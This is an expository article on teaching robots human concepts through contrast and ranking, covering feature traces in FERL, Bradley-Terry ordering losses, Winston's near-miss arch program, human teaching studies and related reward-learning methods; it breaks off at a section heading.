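# Teaching machines human concepts by contrast and ranking instead of demonstration

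## What is a concept, and why can demonstrations fail to convey it?

People often want a machine to respect a property that they recognise on sight but cannot write down as a formula, such as whether a robot arm passes "too close to the laptop" or whether a chatbot's answer is "helpful". They commonly convey such a property by demonstration, giving examples of the wanted behaviour or output that a learning algorithm either imitates or tries to explain. A teacher can also compare cases, for instance by pointing out that one position is closer than another, or by changing a single word so that a friendly review becomes hostile. Robotics, computer vision and language technology all have methods based on the idea that a difference between two cases can carry information that neither case carries alone.

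### Concepts, features and rewards

A concept here is a property a person has in mind, treated as a function that gives each case either a degree, as with "close to the laptop", or a yes or no, as with "too close". Before a robot can use a concept, someone has to write it, or a program has to learn it, as a numerical function of the state, the list of numbers that records where the robot's joints and the objects around it are. When such a function is one ingredient of a reward, it is called a feature, $\phi(s)$. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), a feature has high values where the property is strongly present and values near zero where it is absent. Their laptop feature is highest directly above the laptop and decreases with horizontal distance.

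Knowing a concept is different from knowing how much it matters. How much it matters belongs to the reward function, a function that scores behaviour, which the robot infers from the teacher and then optimizes. In the simplest version a path $\tau$ through the states $s$ earns

$$R_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} \big[\theta_1 \phi_1(s) + \theta_2 \phi_2(s) + \dots\big],$$

where the weights $\theta$ express how much the person cares about each feature. Two people may agree on what counts as close to the laptop and still disagree about how long a detour the laptop is worth. They share $\phi$ and differ in $\theta$. If none of the features involves the laptop, on the other hand, no choice of weights can express a concern for it.

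Engineers traditionally wrote the features by hand, and inevitably left some out. Later methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, learned the reward directly from the raw state instead. Bobu and colleagues objected that these methods use the same few demonstrations to learn both which features exist and how to combine them. They proposed teaching each feature separately first. However, in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, a survey of robot representations, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) concluded that better structure improves task performance but always requires more human effort.

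### One demonstration, many explanations

Suppose the owner of the laptop guides the robot's arm to carry a cup of coffee across the table, bending around the laptop. The robot can copy the bend without knowing what it was for, but if somebody moves the laptop, it has to work that out. The person may want to keep the cup away from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues point out that the person may also have always happened to keep the cup upright, or may simply like curved paths. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) adds that the path may have kept close to a human standing nearby. The paper's simulated version of the task has only five features, but a person may want more of each one, want less of it or not care about it, which gives 242 different preferences.

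Further demonstrations of the same kind leave these explanations standing, and the standard model of a demonstrator shows why. It assumes that people choose better paths more often, without always choosing the best:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R_\theta(\tau')}},$$

where the sum runs over all the paths the person could have taken. Let the laptop sit in the middle of the table every time, so that the more a path curves, the farther it stays from the laptop. In the extreme case the features "curved" and "far from the laptop" have the same value on every possible path. Then only the sum of their two weights enters the formula. Weights of 2 and 0 give each path exactly the same probability as weights of 0 and 2, and the hundredth demonstration favours neither hypothesis any more than the first did. Real features are seldom tied so perfectly, and then extra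 demonstrations do help, though slowly. Habit is a worse problem. If the teacher holds the cup level only because that is how people hold cups, each new demonstration makes the level cup look more deliberate.

If the laptop is moved to the edge of the table, a straight path is already safe. A person who cares about the laptop then goes straight and a person who likes curved paths does not, so a single demonstration distinguishes the two. The problem is therefore that the examples were too similar, not that they were demonstrations.

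Experiments with real robots support this. A spurious feature is a property that accompanies a concept in the training examples but is not part of it. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced one. They trained π0, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, on demonstrations that paired each of two instructions with its own camera viewpoint. When they gave the second instruction under the first viewpoint, the robot tended to carry out the first instruction. It succeeded 20% of the time on these swapped combinations. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, the robot stopped relying on the shortcut and success rose to 75%. More viewpoints did not help by themselves. In a simulated test with a smaller model, the researchers went from two viewpoints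 to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on new combinations dropped to zero.

Sometimes removing demonstrations helps. *CUPID* (2025) describes a robot that pulls a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top. In the training set, each motion occurred more often with a certain background colour. Removing horizontal pulls with a white background raised the success rate to 84%.

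It is less certain how closely a spurious feature must track a concept to mislead a learner. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies agents that learn from rewards instead of demonstrations, and varies how often a superficial cue in the prompt matches the type of task. The agents ran needless searches on mathematics problems when the cue matched 80% or more of the time, and hardly any when it matched 70% or less. Whether the same threshold applies to other cues and larger training runs is unknown.

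Demonstrations can also be ambiguous because the person wasn't paying attention to a feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, gave each feature an attention factor $\beta_i$, so that the probability of a path depends on the product $\beta_i\theta_i$. If someone's demonstrations pass the laptop at all sorts of distances, that product is close to zero, and the robot cannot tell whether the laptop is unimportant ($\theta_i = 0$) or the person was busy keeping the cup level ($\beta_i = 0$). In their user study, twelve people guided a real robot arm after being reminded that the laptop and the bystander both mattered. Three more demonstrations without prompting from the robot made the learned reward slightly worse, by 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the robot first named the feature it was unsure about, the new demonstrations improved the reward by 0.021.

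These numbers are small, and the improvement came more from how the researchers weighted the demonstrations than from better movements. Because they knew which feature the person had attended to, they could count the guided demonstrations more heavily as evidence about that feature. Without this reweighting, the guided demonstrations did no better (−0.017) than the unguided ones.

### The signals

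A teacher can give one of several smaller inputs instead of showing the finished behaviour. With an ordinal signal, the teacher says which of two or more cases has more of something, but not how much. Bobu and colleagues considered asking for numerical labels but rejected the idea because people are notoriously unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences. With a contrastive signal, the teacher chooses cases whose differences show what matters.

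| Signal | What the teacher gives | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature trace | A sequence of states along which the taught feature steadily decreases | Guiding the arm from above the laptop outwards | Both |
| Scene edit | A change to the surroundings while the robot's motion stays fixed | Sliding the laptop away until the same motion is acceptable | Contrastive; both if the teacher records the slide as a trace |
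| Ranked examples | Two or more examples in order | Three deliveries of the cup, from worst to best | Ordinal |
| Minimal pair | Two cases that differ as little as possible but fall on different sides of a concept | The arm at 29 cm ("too close") and at 31 cm ("fine") | Contrastive |
| Counterfactual edit | The smallest change to an existing case that changes its label | "A gripping film" becomes "a tedious film" | Contrastive |
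| Similarity judgement | Which of two cases is more like a third | A zebra is more like a horse than like a tiger | Ordinal |

A counterfactual edit produces a minimal pair, but a teacher can also find a minimal pair among existing examples. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming Based on a Near Miss Approach* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) repeats a well-known example of an edit, in which a bank refused a customer a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. A face is harder to change than a number, so Finzel, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses*, searched existing recordings for the expression of disgust that most resembled a given expression of pain.

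The last column of the table describes what the signals do when they are used well. A feature trace is contrastive only to the extent that little else changes along it, and often much else does. As Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) note in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens the path and changes the arm's posture. Rankings have the same problem as demonstrations if the better examples happen to share an irrelevant property. They also carry little information. A choice between two paths contains at most one bit, which is why, according to Hwang and colleagues, learning a single reward from such choices often takes thousands of them.

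### What an ordering settles and what it leaves open

Teachers make slips, and close calls can go either way, so a learning algorithm needs some rule for how much to trust each comparison. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every case a score and makes the chance of preferring one case to another a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{\phi(a)}}{e^{\phi(a)} + e^{\phi(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\phi(a) - \phi(b))}}.$$

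Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives $1/(1 + 0.37)$, or about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. The learning algorithm adjusts the scores to make the teacher's comparisons as probable as possible.

The score can apply to a whole path or a whole answer. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) applies the model to a single feature, so "preferring" one state to another means only that it has more of the feature. Because the feature runs from 0 to 1, the formula as written implies that people judge even the starkest comparison (directly above the laptop against far away from it) correctly only 73% of the time.

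A ranking gives the order of items but not the distances between them. If three positions of the cup are ranked by closeness to the laptop, scores of 3, 2 and 1 reproduce the ranking, but so do 1,000, 2 and 1, or any other scores in the same order. Repeated comparisons can also reveal the spacing if the teacher is slightly inconsistent. If a teacher reverses one pair 27% of the time and another pair 5% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model makes the second gap about three times as wide as the first. This estimate assumes that the probability of a reversal depends on the gap through a logistic curve. If the teacher never reverses a pair, wider gaps always fit slightly better, so the estimated gaps grow without limit.

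Even perfect spacing between scores would not show where "too close" begins, because adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities. Finding the cut-off takes separate information, and yes-or-no answers about particular cases are enough. The minimal pair in the table places the boundary between 29 and 31 cm. Bobu and colleagues had the same problem with feature traces, since knowing that the feature falls along each trace does not ensure that different traces start and end at the same values. They therefore assumed that every trace starts near 1 and ends near 0, and let the teacher enter a rating where this was untrue.

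### Winston's arch

Teaching by close contrast goes back to Patrick Winston, whose 1970 program learned simple structures made of toy blocks. Minsky and Papert (1971) describe one of its lessons scene by scene in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*. The teacher first shows two upright blocks with a third lying across them and labels the scene an arch. The program stores a description of the scene as a network of objects and relations such as "supports". The description includes everything the program detected but doesn't indicate what is essential, so the program is in much the same position as a robot after one demonstration.

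In the next scene, the two uprights touch. The program compares the scene with its stored descriptions, finds that the arch is the closest match, and lists contact between the uprights as the difference. The teacher rejects the scene, and the program marks contact as forbidden. The third scene lacks the support relations. The teacher rejects it too, and the program marks support as required. Finally, the teacher shows an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick and accepts it. The program looks for the smallest class it knows that contains both bricks and wedges, finds "prism", and widens the description to allow any prism on top. After four scenes, the program describes an arch as a prism resting on two upright blocks that do not touch.

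Winston called the rejected scenes near misses because, as he explains in a lecture available from MIT OpenCourseWare, they are not very different from the model. When a rejected scene differs from an arch in only one relation, that relation must be the reason for the rejection. Rabold and colleagues give a plain tower of cubes as an example of a far miss. It differs from an arch in so many ways that a learner can infer almost nothing from its rejection.

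Minsky and Papert acknowledged that the concept the program learned depended on which examples the teacher chose, their order and the concepts the program already had. A bad order could mislead it so much that the lesson had to start again. In another lesson, the program had learned to recognise columns of three blocks, and the teacher then showed it a column of four. The only class it knew that contained both three and four was "integer", so it generalised the concept to columns of any number of blocks. The designers had also supplied the relations, along with a rule that support and contact matter more than colour. Much of what a modern system has to learn was therefore built in before the program was shown its first scene.

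### How people teach when left to themselves

Winston knew how his program worked and could choose his near misses to suit it. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) tested whether people without that knowledge would think of using near misses. They used four rules about strings of characters: three or more letters *a* and nothing else; exactly five digits; anything that ends in *s*; and anything in square brackets. Forty workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read the rules in plain English and wrote examples to help a friend learn them, marking each string as fitting the rule or not. They could write as many examples of either sort as they liked. The researchers didn't mention near misses or offer a bonus for being helpful. They excluded one participant as a possible duplicate.

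The remaining 39 wrote between 1 and 13 examples per rule and mislabelled 6.6% of them. Their negative examples tended to lie just outside the rule, and many were light edits of a positive one. For the five-digit rule, someone gave 12345 as correct and 1234A as wrong; for the bracket rule, someone paired [dog] with dog. To check whether this pattern was due to chance, the researchers grouped strings that were within two single-character changes of each other. Each set of examples formed 3.27 groups on average, compared with about 5 expected by chance. The positive example came first in 102 groups and the negative one in 28, and people usually finished one group before starting the next.

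This habit may depend on the kind of concept. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people taught the boundaries of a rectangle by marking points inside and outside it. They put the outside points close to the boundary but not close to the inside points, so the outside points were near misses but didn't form minimal pairs with the inside ones.

The examples also worked on human learners. Ouyang and Frank showed each set to ten people, who had to guess the rule. Results varied with the rule and with the teacher's effort, as some teachers had written only one string, but people could often guess the rule from a few well-chosen examples.

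They then compared two computer learners on the same material. The ordinary one checked only which rules agreed with the labels. The other, the "pedagogical" learner, also considered how likely a helpful teacher would be to pick exactly these examples to teach a given rule. For example, the strings 12345 (correct) and 1234A (wrong) fit "exactly five digits" and "any number of digits" equally well, but a teacher with the looser rule in mind would probably have shown a number of some other length. The pedagogical learner did at least as well as the ordinary one at every setting they tried, and in one case it reached 80% accuracy against the ordinary learner's 25%. Its task was easy, though. For each rule, it chose among only three candidates, the correct one and two similar distractors, because searching all possible rules would have taken too much computation.

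Ouyang and Frank conjectured that such a learner may also be harmed more by a careless teacher, since it reads intention into every example, including the mislabelled ones. They also conjectured that near misses and minimal pairs might not be possible when the concept is a quantity, such as distance from a laptop, instead of a yes or no.

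## How do feature traces teach a robot a concept?

In Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), a person teaches a robot a quantity, such as closeness to a laptop, by moving the robot's arm so that the quantity decreases. Bobu and colleagues presented FERL at a conference in 2021 and extended it a year later.

The robot starts a task with a few known features and a guess at how much each one matters. When the person pushes the arm off its path, the robot checks whether those features can account for the push. If they can, it adjusts their weights and carries on. Otherwise it pauses, asks for feature traces, trains a neural network on them and adds the network to its list of features. It then works out what the push meant for the reward.

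### Noticing that a feature is missing

The check depends on how efficient the push was. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, assume that a person first decides how the path should change in terms of the known features, and then picks a push that achieves this with little effort. The robot measures the push $u$ as a set of forces on its joints and estimates how the push would bend its path. It then looks for the weakest push $u^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Its confidence that those features explain the push is

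$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2c\,\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)},$$

where $k$ is the number of forces in the push and $c$ expresses how much people dislike effort.

Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height above the table. The person pushes the arm almost straight down with a strength of 1.1 when 1 would have been enough, so the squares of the two strengths differ by 0.21. Later the person twists the arm with a strength of 5 to stop the cup from tipping, and the cup drops as far as a push of 1 would have moved it. The difference is now 24, and the confidence is more than a hundred times lower. The twist used far more strength than lowering the cup required, so it was probably meant to do something else. FERL prompts the person for traces when the confidence falls below 0.1, a threshold that the researchers did not tune extensively.

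A robot without this check interprets every push in terms of the features it has. In one of the 2020 examples, the robot's only feature was distance from the table, and the person kept correcting it to hold a mug upright. The robot without the check changed its weight on table distance, and its path began to oscillate. The confidence estimate made the robot mostly disregard the pushes and move smoothly, but it still didn't learn to hold the mug upright. Before FERL, a robot that detected a missing feature could only leave its reward unchanged or stop the task.

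The same idea works for demonstrations if $\beta$ multiplies the reward in the standard model of a demonstrator. A low $\beta$ then describes someone who seems to act at random. Bobu and colleagues gave a robot with features for speed, the table and the laptop a perfect simulated demonstration of staying close to the table. The robot found the right weights with high confidence. A real person's demonstration of the same preference led to the same weights with somewhat lower confidence. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup away from a person's body, for which the robot had no feature, its belief spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest confidence levels.

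However, an incomplete list of features can still fit the input fairly well. The robot then attributes the remaining mismatch to slight imprecision by the teacher instead of a missing concept. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as robots get richer sets of features, because a richer set can explain more pushes, and they think only much more input would expose the error. It is also unclear how often FERL asks at the right moment, because its experiments measured how good the learned rewards were, not the timing of its requests.

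Merker and colleagues' robot used the variance in demonstrations to identify features whose importance was unclear, and asked about them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) detects such features in a similar way and resolves the uncertainty with targeted preference questions. It relies on a list of candidate features, whereas FERL is for cases where the right feature is not on any list.

### From a trace to a feature

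To give a trace for the laptop feature, the person places the robot's hand above the middle of the laptop and guides it outwards until the distance feels comfortable. The robot records the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ and assumes that $\phi(s_i) \geq \phi(s_j)$ whenever $i < j$. The person doesn't have to score any position or move at an even speed.

The feature itself is a small neural network, $\phi_\psi$, which takes in a state and puts out a number. Training adjusts its parameters $\psi$. Every earlier state in a trace forms a pair with every later one, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability $P(s \succ s')$ that the earlier state $s$ has more of the feature. The ordering loss adds up the network's errors over all these pairs:

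$$L_{\text{ord}} = -\sum_{(s,s')} \log P(s \succ s').$$

The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the network scores the earlier state one point higher than the later one, and 1.31 if it scores the earlier state one point lower.

This loss compares states only within a trace. Imagine one trace that starts just above the laptop and another that starts half a metre higher. A network could give values falling from 9 to 8 along the low trace and from 2 to 1 along the high one. Both orderings would be correct, but the network would have learned to treat height as a large part of closeness, when the teacher meant horizontal distance only. Bobu and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which pairs every start with every other start and every end with every other end:

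$$L_{\text{equiv}} = -\sum_{(s,s')} \big[\log P(s \succ s') + \log P(s' \succ s)\big].$$

Each pair now counts in both directions, so the loss is lowest when the network gives both states the same score. The loss is 1.39 when the scores are equal and 1.63 when they differ by 1. The researchers also tried penalising the squared difference between the scores, but this produced worse features. Training minimises $L_{\text{ord}} + \lambda L_{\text{equiv}}$, where $\lambda$ balances the two losses. The robot then rescales the resulting feature so that its weight can be compared with the weights of other features.

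Some traces cannot run from the highest value to the lowest. A teacher may want to start halfway between two objects, where the feature is present but weaker than directly above either of them. The teacher can then enter a percentage for the start, the end or both. If $v_0$ is the start value as a fraction of the feature's range, the equivalence loss uses

$$\phi'(s_0) = \phi(s_0) + (1 - v_0)(\phi_{\max} - \phi_{\min})$$

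in place of $\phi(s_0)$. For a start at 30%, this adds 70% of the range before the comparison with the other starts. The adjusted value matches a full-strength start only if the real value is 30% of the way up, which is what the teacher entered. For an end value $v_n$, the formula subtracts $v_n$ times the range from $\phi(s_n)$.

### How much a trace contains

Traces in the 2022 experiments were 31 states long on average. Any two states in a trace form a pair, so a trace of that length gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces give 4,650. Ten starts make 45 pairs and ten ends make another 45, for a total of 90 equivalence pairs. (The 2021 paper gives the average length as 39 states, which would mean 741 ordered pairs per trace.)

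The ordered pairs outnumber the equivalence pairs by about fifty to one. Bobu and colleagues warn that this imbalance can lead training to a function whose starting values differ widely between traces, as do its ending values. They added each equivalence pair five times and multiplied its loss by ten, which gives the 90 pairs roughly the influence of 4,500 pairs.

Most of the 4,650 comparisons are redundant, because the 30 comparisons between neighbouring states in each trace already imply the other 435. If the robot recorded its position twice as often, the same gesture would produce 61 states and 1,830 pairs, but the person would have taught it almost nothing more. Anything else that changed steadily along the trace, such as the distance to the edge of the table, also differs in every pair, so all 465 pairs leave the same ambiguity as one pair would. A single mistake, such as letting the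 hand drift back towards the laptop, reverses many pairs at once.

Bobu and colleagues remark that giving the same trace ten times is no different from giving it once, even though it produces ten times as many pairs. A trace from another direction or height adds evidence because the accidental changes along it are different. The redundant pairs probably still help in training. A teacher can easily put neighbouring states in the wrong order because their feature values are nearly equal, but can hardly confuse the two ends of a trace.

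### Putting the feature into the reward

Nothing in the traces indicates whether being close to the laptop is good or bad. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero and goes back to the push that prompted the lesson. Let $\tau$ be the path it had planned, $\tau_H$ the path as bent by the push, and $\Phi$ the sum of the new feature along a path. The new weight is

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\tau_H) - \Phi(\tau)\big),$$

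where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. (The papers print a minus sign, which suits weights that count as costs.) If the push lowered the total closeness to the laptop from 6 to 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the weight goes from 0 to −2, and from then on closeness to the laptop lowers the reward. The robot changes only this one weight, because earlier research had found that people correct one feature at a time more easily than several. It then plans a new path and continues the task.

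FERL can also start with an empty feature list. In this offline version, the person first teaches every feature with traces. The robot still needs a few demonstrations of the whole task to estimate the features' weights.

### Tests with expert teachers

Bobu and colleagues first tested the features alone, on a JACO robot arm with seven joints. Someone familiar with the algorithm gave the traces.

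| Feature | What it measures | How the teacher moves the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Height of the hand above the table | From high up down to the table |
| Coffee | How far the cup is from upright | From upside down to upright |
| Laptop | Horizontal closeness to the laptop, within 30 cm | From above the laptop outwards, in several directions and at several heights |
| Test laptop location | The same, but with the laptop in a new place during the test | The same, with the laptop in various places |
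| Proxemics | Horizontal closeness to a person, reaching farther in front than to the sides | From directly in front of the person outwards, farther to the front than to the sides |
| Between objects | Closeness to either of two objects and, less strongly, to the line between them | Outwards from an object or from the line, with some start and end values entered by hand |

They collected 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the "test laptop location" and "between objects" features. They trained networks on random subsets of increasing size, ten times for each size, and compared the networks' outputs with the true formulas at 10,000 positions throughout the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Errors generally fell as the number of traces grew, and varied less from one subset to another. The networks learned the "table" and "laptop" features well from only four traces. With ten traces,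 they learned the general shape of "between objects" but not the finer detail.

The formal test of quality compared the trained networks with untrained ones, which are easy to beat. Plots of the learned features next to the true ones are better evidence, and for most of the six features, the learned and true versions look very similar.

The researchers also had to limit the networks' input. A full description of the scene, with joint angles, positions and orientations, took 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and networks trained on it often picked up spurious features. With the input reduced to 36 numbers, the networks still had trouble with proxemics and the test laptop location. The main results therefore come from networks that received either positions or orientations, but not both. An automatic procedure chose correctly between the two about 85% of the time. When the researchers gave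 the between-objects network only the nine coordinates it needed, the missing detail appeared.

The researchers then tested whether good features lead to good rewards. In each of three tasks, the robot knew two features and lacked a third (the laptop, the table or proxemics). One of the known features, the cup's angle, had no effect on the true reward, so the robot also had to learn to ignore it. The baseline was deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trained a neural network on demonstrations of the task and also had access to the known features. The researchers chose demonstrations with varied starts and goals, including some that targeted the missing feature. A demonstration contained 61 states on average, so with ten inputs each, the baseline had about 610 states to learn from and FERL had about 310.

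FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data. It improved steadily with more traces, while the other method's reward did not improve steadily with more demonstrations and varied widely depending on which ones were used. The researchers also had the robot plan paths between 100 random pairs of starts and goals, and the paths based on FERL's reward scored better on the true reward.

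The demonstrations give the robot more states than the traces do. But with each trace the person also tells the robot that one feature is changing and in which direction, whereas with a 61-state demonstration the person tells it only that the path as a whole is good. The experiment didn't compare how much of the teacher's time each method took. Bobu and colleagues accept that the rival method might catch up with more demonstrations, though this would mean more work for the person.

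Demonstrations were more competitive when the reward was simple. In the offline tests, the true reward consisted of one, two or three features. For the three-feature task, FERL used up to 30 traces and 3 demonstrations (roughly 1,100 states), while deep inverse reinforcement learning used 30 demonstrations (about 1,900 states). With the table feature alone, deep inverse reinforcement learning eventually learned a good reward, and the robot's paths were as good as FERL's. FERL did better on the two more complex rewards. Across all three tasks, the difference in path quality was not statistically significant, but it became significant when the researchers left out the easy task.

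### Twelve novices with a mouse

All of these teachers knew the algorithm. To test whether others could use it, Bobu and colleagues recruited twelve people from their campus, eleven of them men. The pandemic prevented them from using the real arm, so participants dragged a simulated one with a mouse. They watched a video, read a manual and practised for ten minutes on a feature for distance from a person. They then saw what the robot had learned and heard how they could have taught it better. Finally, they gave ten traces each for the table, laptop and proxemics features.

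The novices' features had errors much closer to those of the experts' features than to those of untrained networks. The difference between novices and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but the study had too few people to conclude that the two groups were equal, and the researchers expected some loss of quality. Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give but found the mouse frustrating.

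The researchers then used these features to build rewards. In the tasks with one missing feature, the rival method again learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, while FERL used features that novices had taught in the simulator. FERL still produced clearly better rewards. When the whole reward had to come from the novices' features, however, FERL had no reliable advantage over the expert demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the simulator, because it is hard to trace a path through three-dimensional space on a flat screen. The number of features taught by novices probably mattered too. In the tasks with one missing feature, the other features were exact formulas, but in the offline tasks, all two or three features contained novices' errors.

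In both comparisons, an expert also supplied the corrections or demonstrations that set the weights, while the novices taught only features. The study didn't test the rival method with demonstrations by novices, so it doesn't show whether ordinary people are better at teaching features or giving demonstrations.

### What traces cannot easily teach

The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers named each feature for them and described it precisely. Someone who pushes a robot away from a laptop at home has to work out which property prompted the push. Some properties may also be too abstract to trace. A person may want the robot to move in a way that feels comfortable without knowing where comfort is highest or which way it decreases. Discontinuous features, such as a line the robot must never cross, are awkward to trace because there is no gradual decline for the hand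 to follow. FERL also has no way to reject a badly learned feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest showing the person what the robot has learned, or checking whether the new feature explains the original push.

Traces also have to begin where the feature is strongest, and for many features that is somewhere people don't want the robot to be, such as right in front of someone's face. In *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024) avoided this by letting the teacher move a virtual arm through a headset. They repeated the table, laptop and proxemics lessons on a different robot, the UR5e, with 20 traces per feature, and compared the virtual arm with the physical one. The errors were similar, except that for the laptop they were lower with the headset, which displayed a translucent column above the laptop to show the teacher where to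 start. The researchers gave all the traces themselves, so the study confirms that the method works on another robot but doesn't show how well novices can use it.

In a second test, in October 2026, Ngui and colleagues from the same group found a clearer weakness. FERL could learn the laptop feature from arm traces when the laptop was the only object. With a cup beside the laptop, neither FERL nor any of the three newer networks they tried could learn from arm traces that the laptop was the object that mattered. All four learned high values around the original positions of both objects. The researchers tackled this problem by having the teacher move objects instead of the arm.

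People can now also supply a missing feature through language. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person who sees the robot make a mistake says something like "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the robot's features already cover the complaint and, if they don't, writes code for a new one. It can also broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that no longer seem relevant. The robot still learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

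The ability to broaden and remove features mattered. In a simulated grid world, scored from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best), an earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00 when a missing feature was the only fault, but 0.59 when the robot needed to broaden a feature it already had. The paper compares different ways of using language but doesn't test any of them against traces. Words have an obvious advantage when a property has a name, but "don't spill coffee on my laptop" doesn't specify how far from the laptop the coffee should stay, while a trace ends at the distance where the person felt comfortable.

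### From coordinates to camera data

FERL assumes the robot has the laptop's coordinates. A robot with a depth camera instead starts with a point cloud, a large set of points that mark the visible surfaces of objects. Learning a concept directly from point clouds can take thousands of labelled examples, far more than most people would be willing to give.

Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, got around this with a method they call Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping. It uses a simulator, which holds the exact position, orientation and size of every object, as well as the point cloud a camera would record. The teacher labels each simulated scene 1 or 0, for instance for whether the mug is near the can. A small network learns the concept from these labels and the exact measurements, then labels 80,000 random scenes. Because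 the measurements and the point cloud describe the same scene, a larger network can learn to predict those labels from the point clouds alone. The real robot needs only the larger network.

The teacher here gives yes-or-no labels, not traces, so the choice of scenes matters. For most of the concepts, random scenes contained only about eight positive examples for every hundred negative ones. The program therefore mixed random scenes with scenes that the small network rated close to 0.5, where its prediction was least certain, and with slightly altered copies of examples with the rarer label. Ouyang and Frank's human teachers had chosen similar cases, but here the program chooses the scenes and the person only labels them.

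The teacher also answered three general questions, such as whether the size of the objects matters. Each answer could remove irrelevant measurements from the small network's input. This sped up learning for all nine concepts in the study, which included "above", "near", "upright" and "in front of".

After 500 labels, the larger network classified at least 80% of test scenes correctly for most of the concepts, where guessing would give 50%. A network of the same design that learned directly from the point clouds of the labelled scenes reached about 70% on the three concepts that depend only on where the objects are. On the other six, which require knowing things like which way up a bowl goes, it did no better than chance. In a harder test, the computer had to move an object until the concept applied. It succeeded more than half the time with the bootstrapped concepts, but barely more than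 10% of the time with several of the directly learned ones.

In another test, the teacher arranged the scenes as well as labeling them, and the larger network reached 80% after only 200 examples. But an experienced user needed ten minutes to arrange and label 100 scenes, compared with two minutes to label 100 ready-made ones. At those rates, the 200 arranged scenes would take about twenty minutes, while labeling the 500 ready-made scenes would take about ten.

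The timings came from a real user, but the researchers generated the labels in the experiments from formulas for the true concepts. The small network performed reasonably well when they flipped between 1% and 10% of the labels at random, but much worse at 25%. Real teachers probably make most of their mistakes on borderline scenes, which the program is designed to select, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that random errors may be a poor model of human ones. They also tested the concepts on a real Franka robot arm, which found good positions for objects it had never seen. It sometimes knocked one object into the other because the concepts covered where an object should go but not how to avoid a collision on the way.

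## How can a teacher show a robot which feature matters when several change together?

A feature trace that moves a robot's arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the cup beside the laptop. The trace then fits "close to the cup" just as well as "close to the laptop", even if the teacher guides the arm steadily.

A teacher can show the robot which feature matters by moving the objects instead of the arm, or by judging which of the robot's movements are alike. A robot can also use a later correction, made after the objects have moved, to work out which object a feature belongs to.

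### When the robot already knows the features

The problem is easier when the robot already has the right feature and only needs to learn its weight. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) had the robot assume that each push is meant to correct a single feature. It calculates how much the push changed each feature and updates only the weight of the one that changed most. In a simulation, a person wanted the cup closer to the table but kept accidentally pulling it towards their body. A robot that updated every weight also learned from the accidental pulls, and the person had to correct it during 5.24 time steps on average. With the one-feature rule, this fell to 3.56.

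In a test with twelve people and a real robot arm, the rule produced more accurate weights when both the cup's angle and its height needed correcting. When only the height needed correcting, the rule was no better overall, and the robot learned the height less accurately. The rule also picks the wrong feature whenever the accidental change is larger than the intended one.

A robot can also ask the teacher which feature matters. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) showed people two ways of driving a simulated car, asked which they preferred, and then asked which feature, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible for their choice. Ten people answered 20 questions with this follow-up and 20 without it. When they later compared the driving learned from each set, they chose the version trained with follow-ups 74% of the time. Some of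 the improvement may have come from the choice of questions. To make the follow-up useful, the program searched for pairs that differed in only a few features, and such pairs are probably easier to compare.

With a language model, the person no longer has to choose from a list. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets people push the robot and speak at the same time. If someone steers a car aside and says "Stay away from the cones!", a language model picks out the cone feature, and the robot mostly leaves its other weights unchanged. This reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with learning from pushes alone or combining the two signals by simpler rules. If the person says only "Stay away!" near a cone and a puddle, the language model may still mark both as relevant and suggest a cautious change.

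All three methods need a list that already contains the right feature, and the last two also need a person who can put that feature into words.

### Moving the objects instead of the arm

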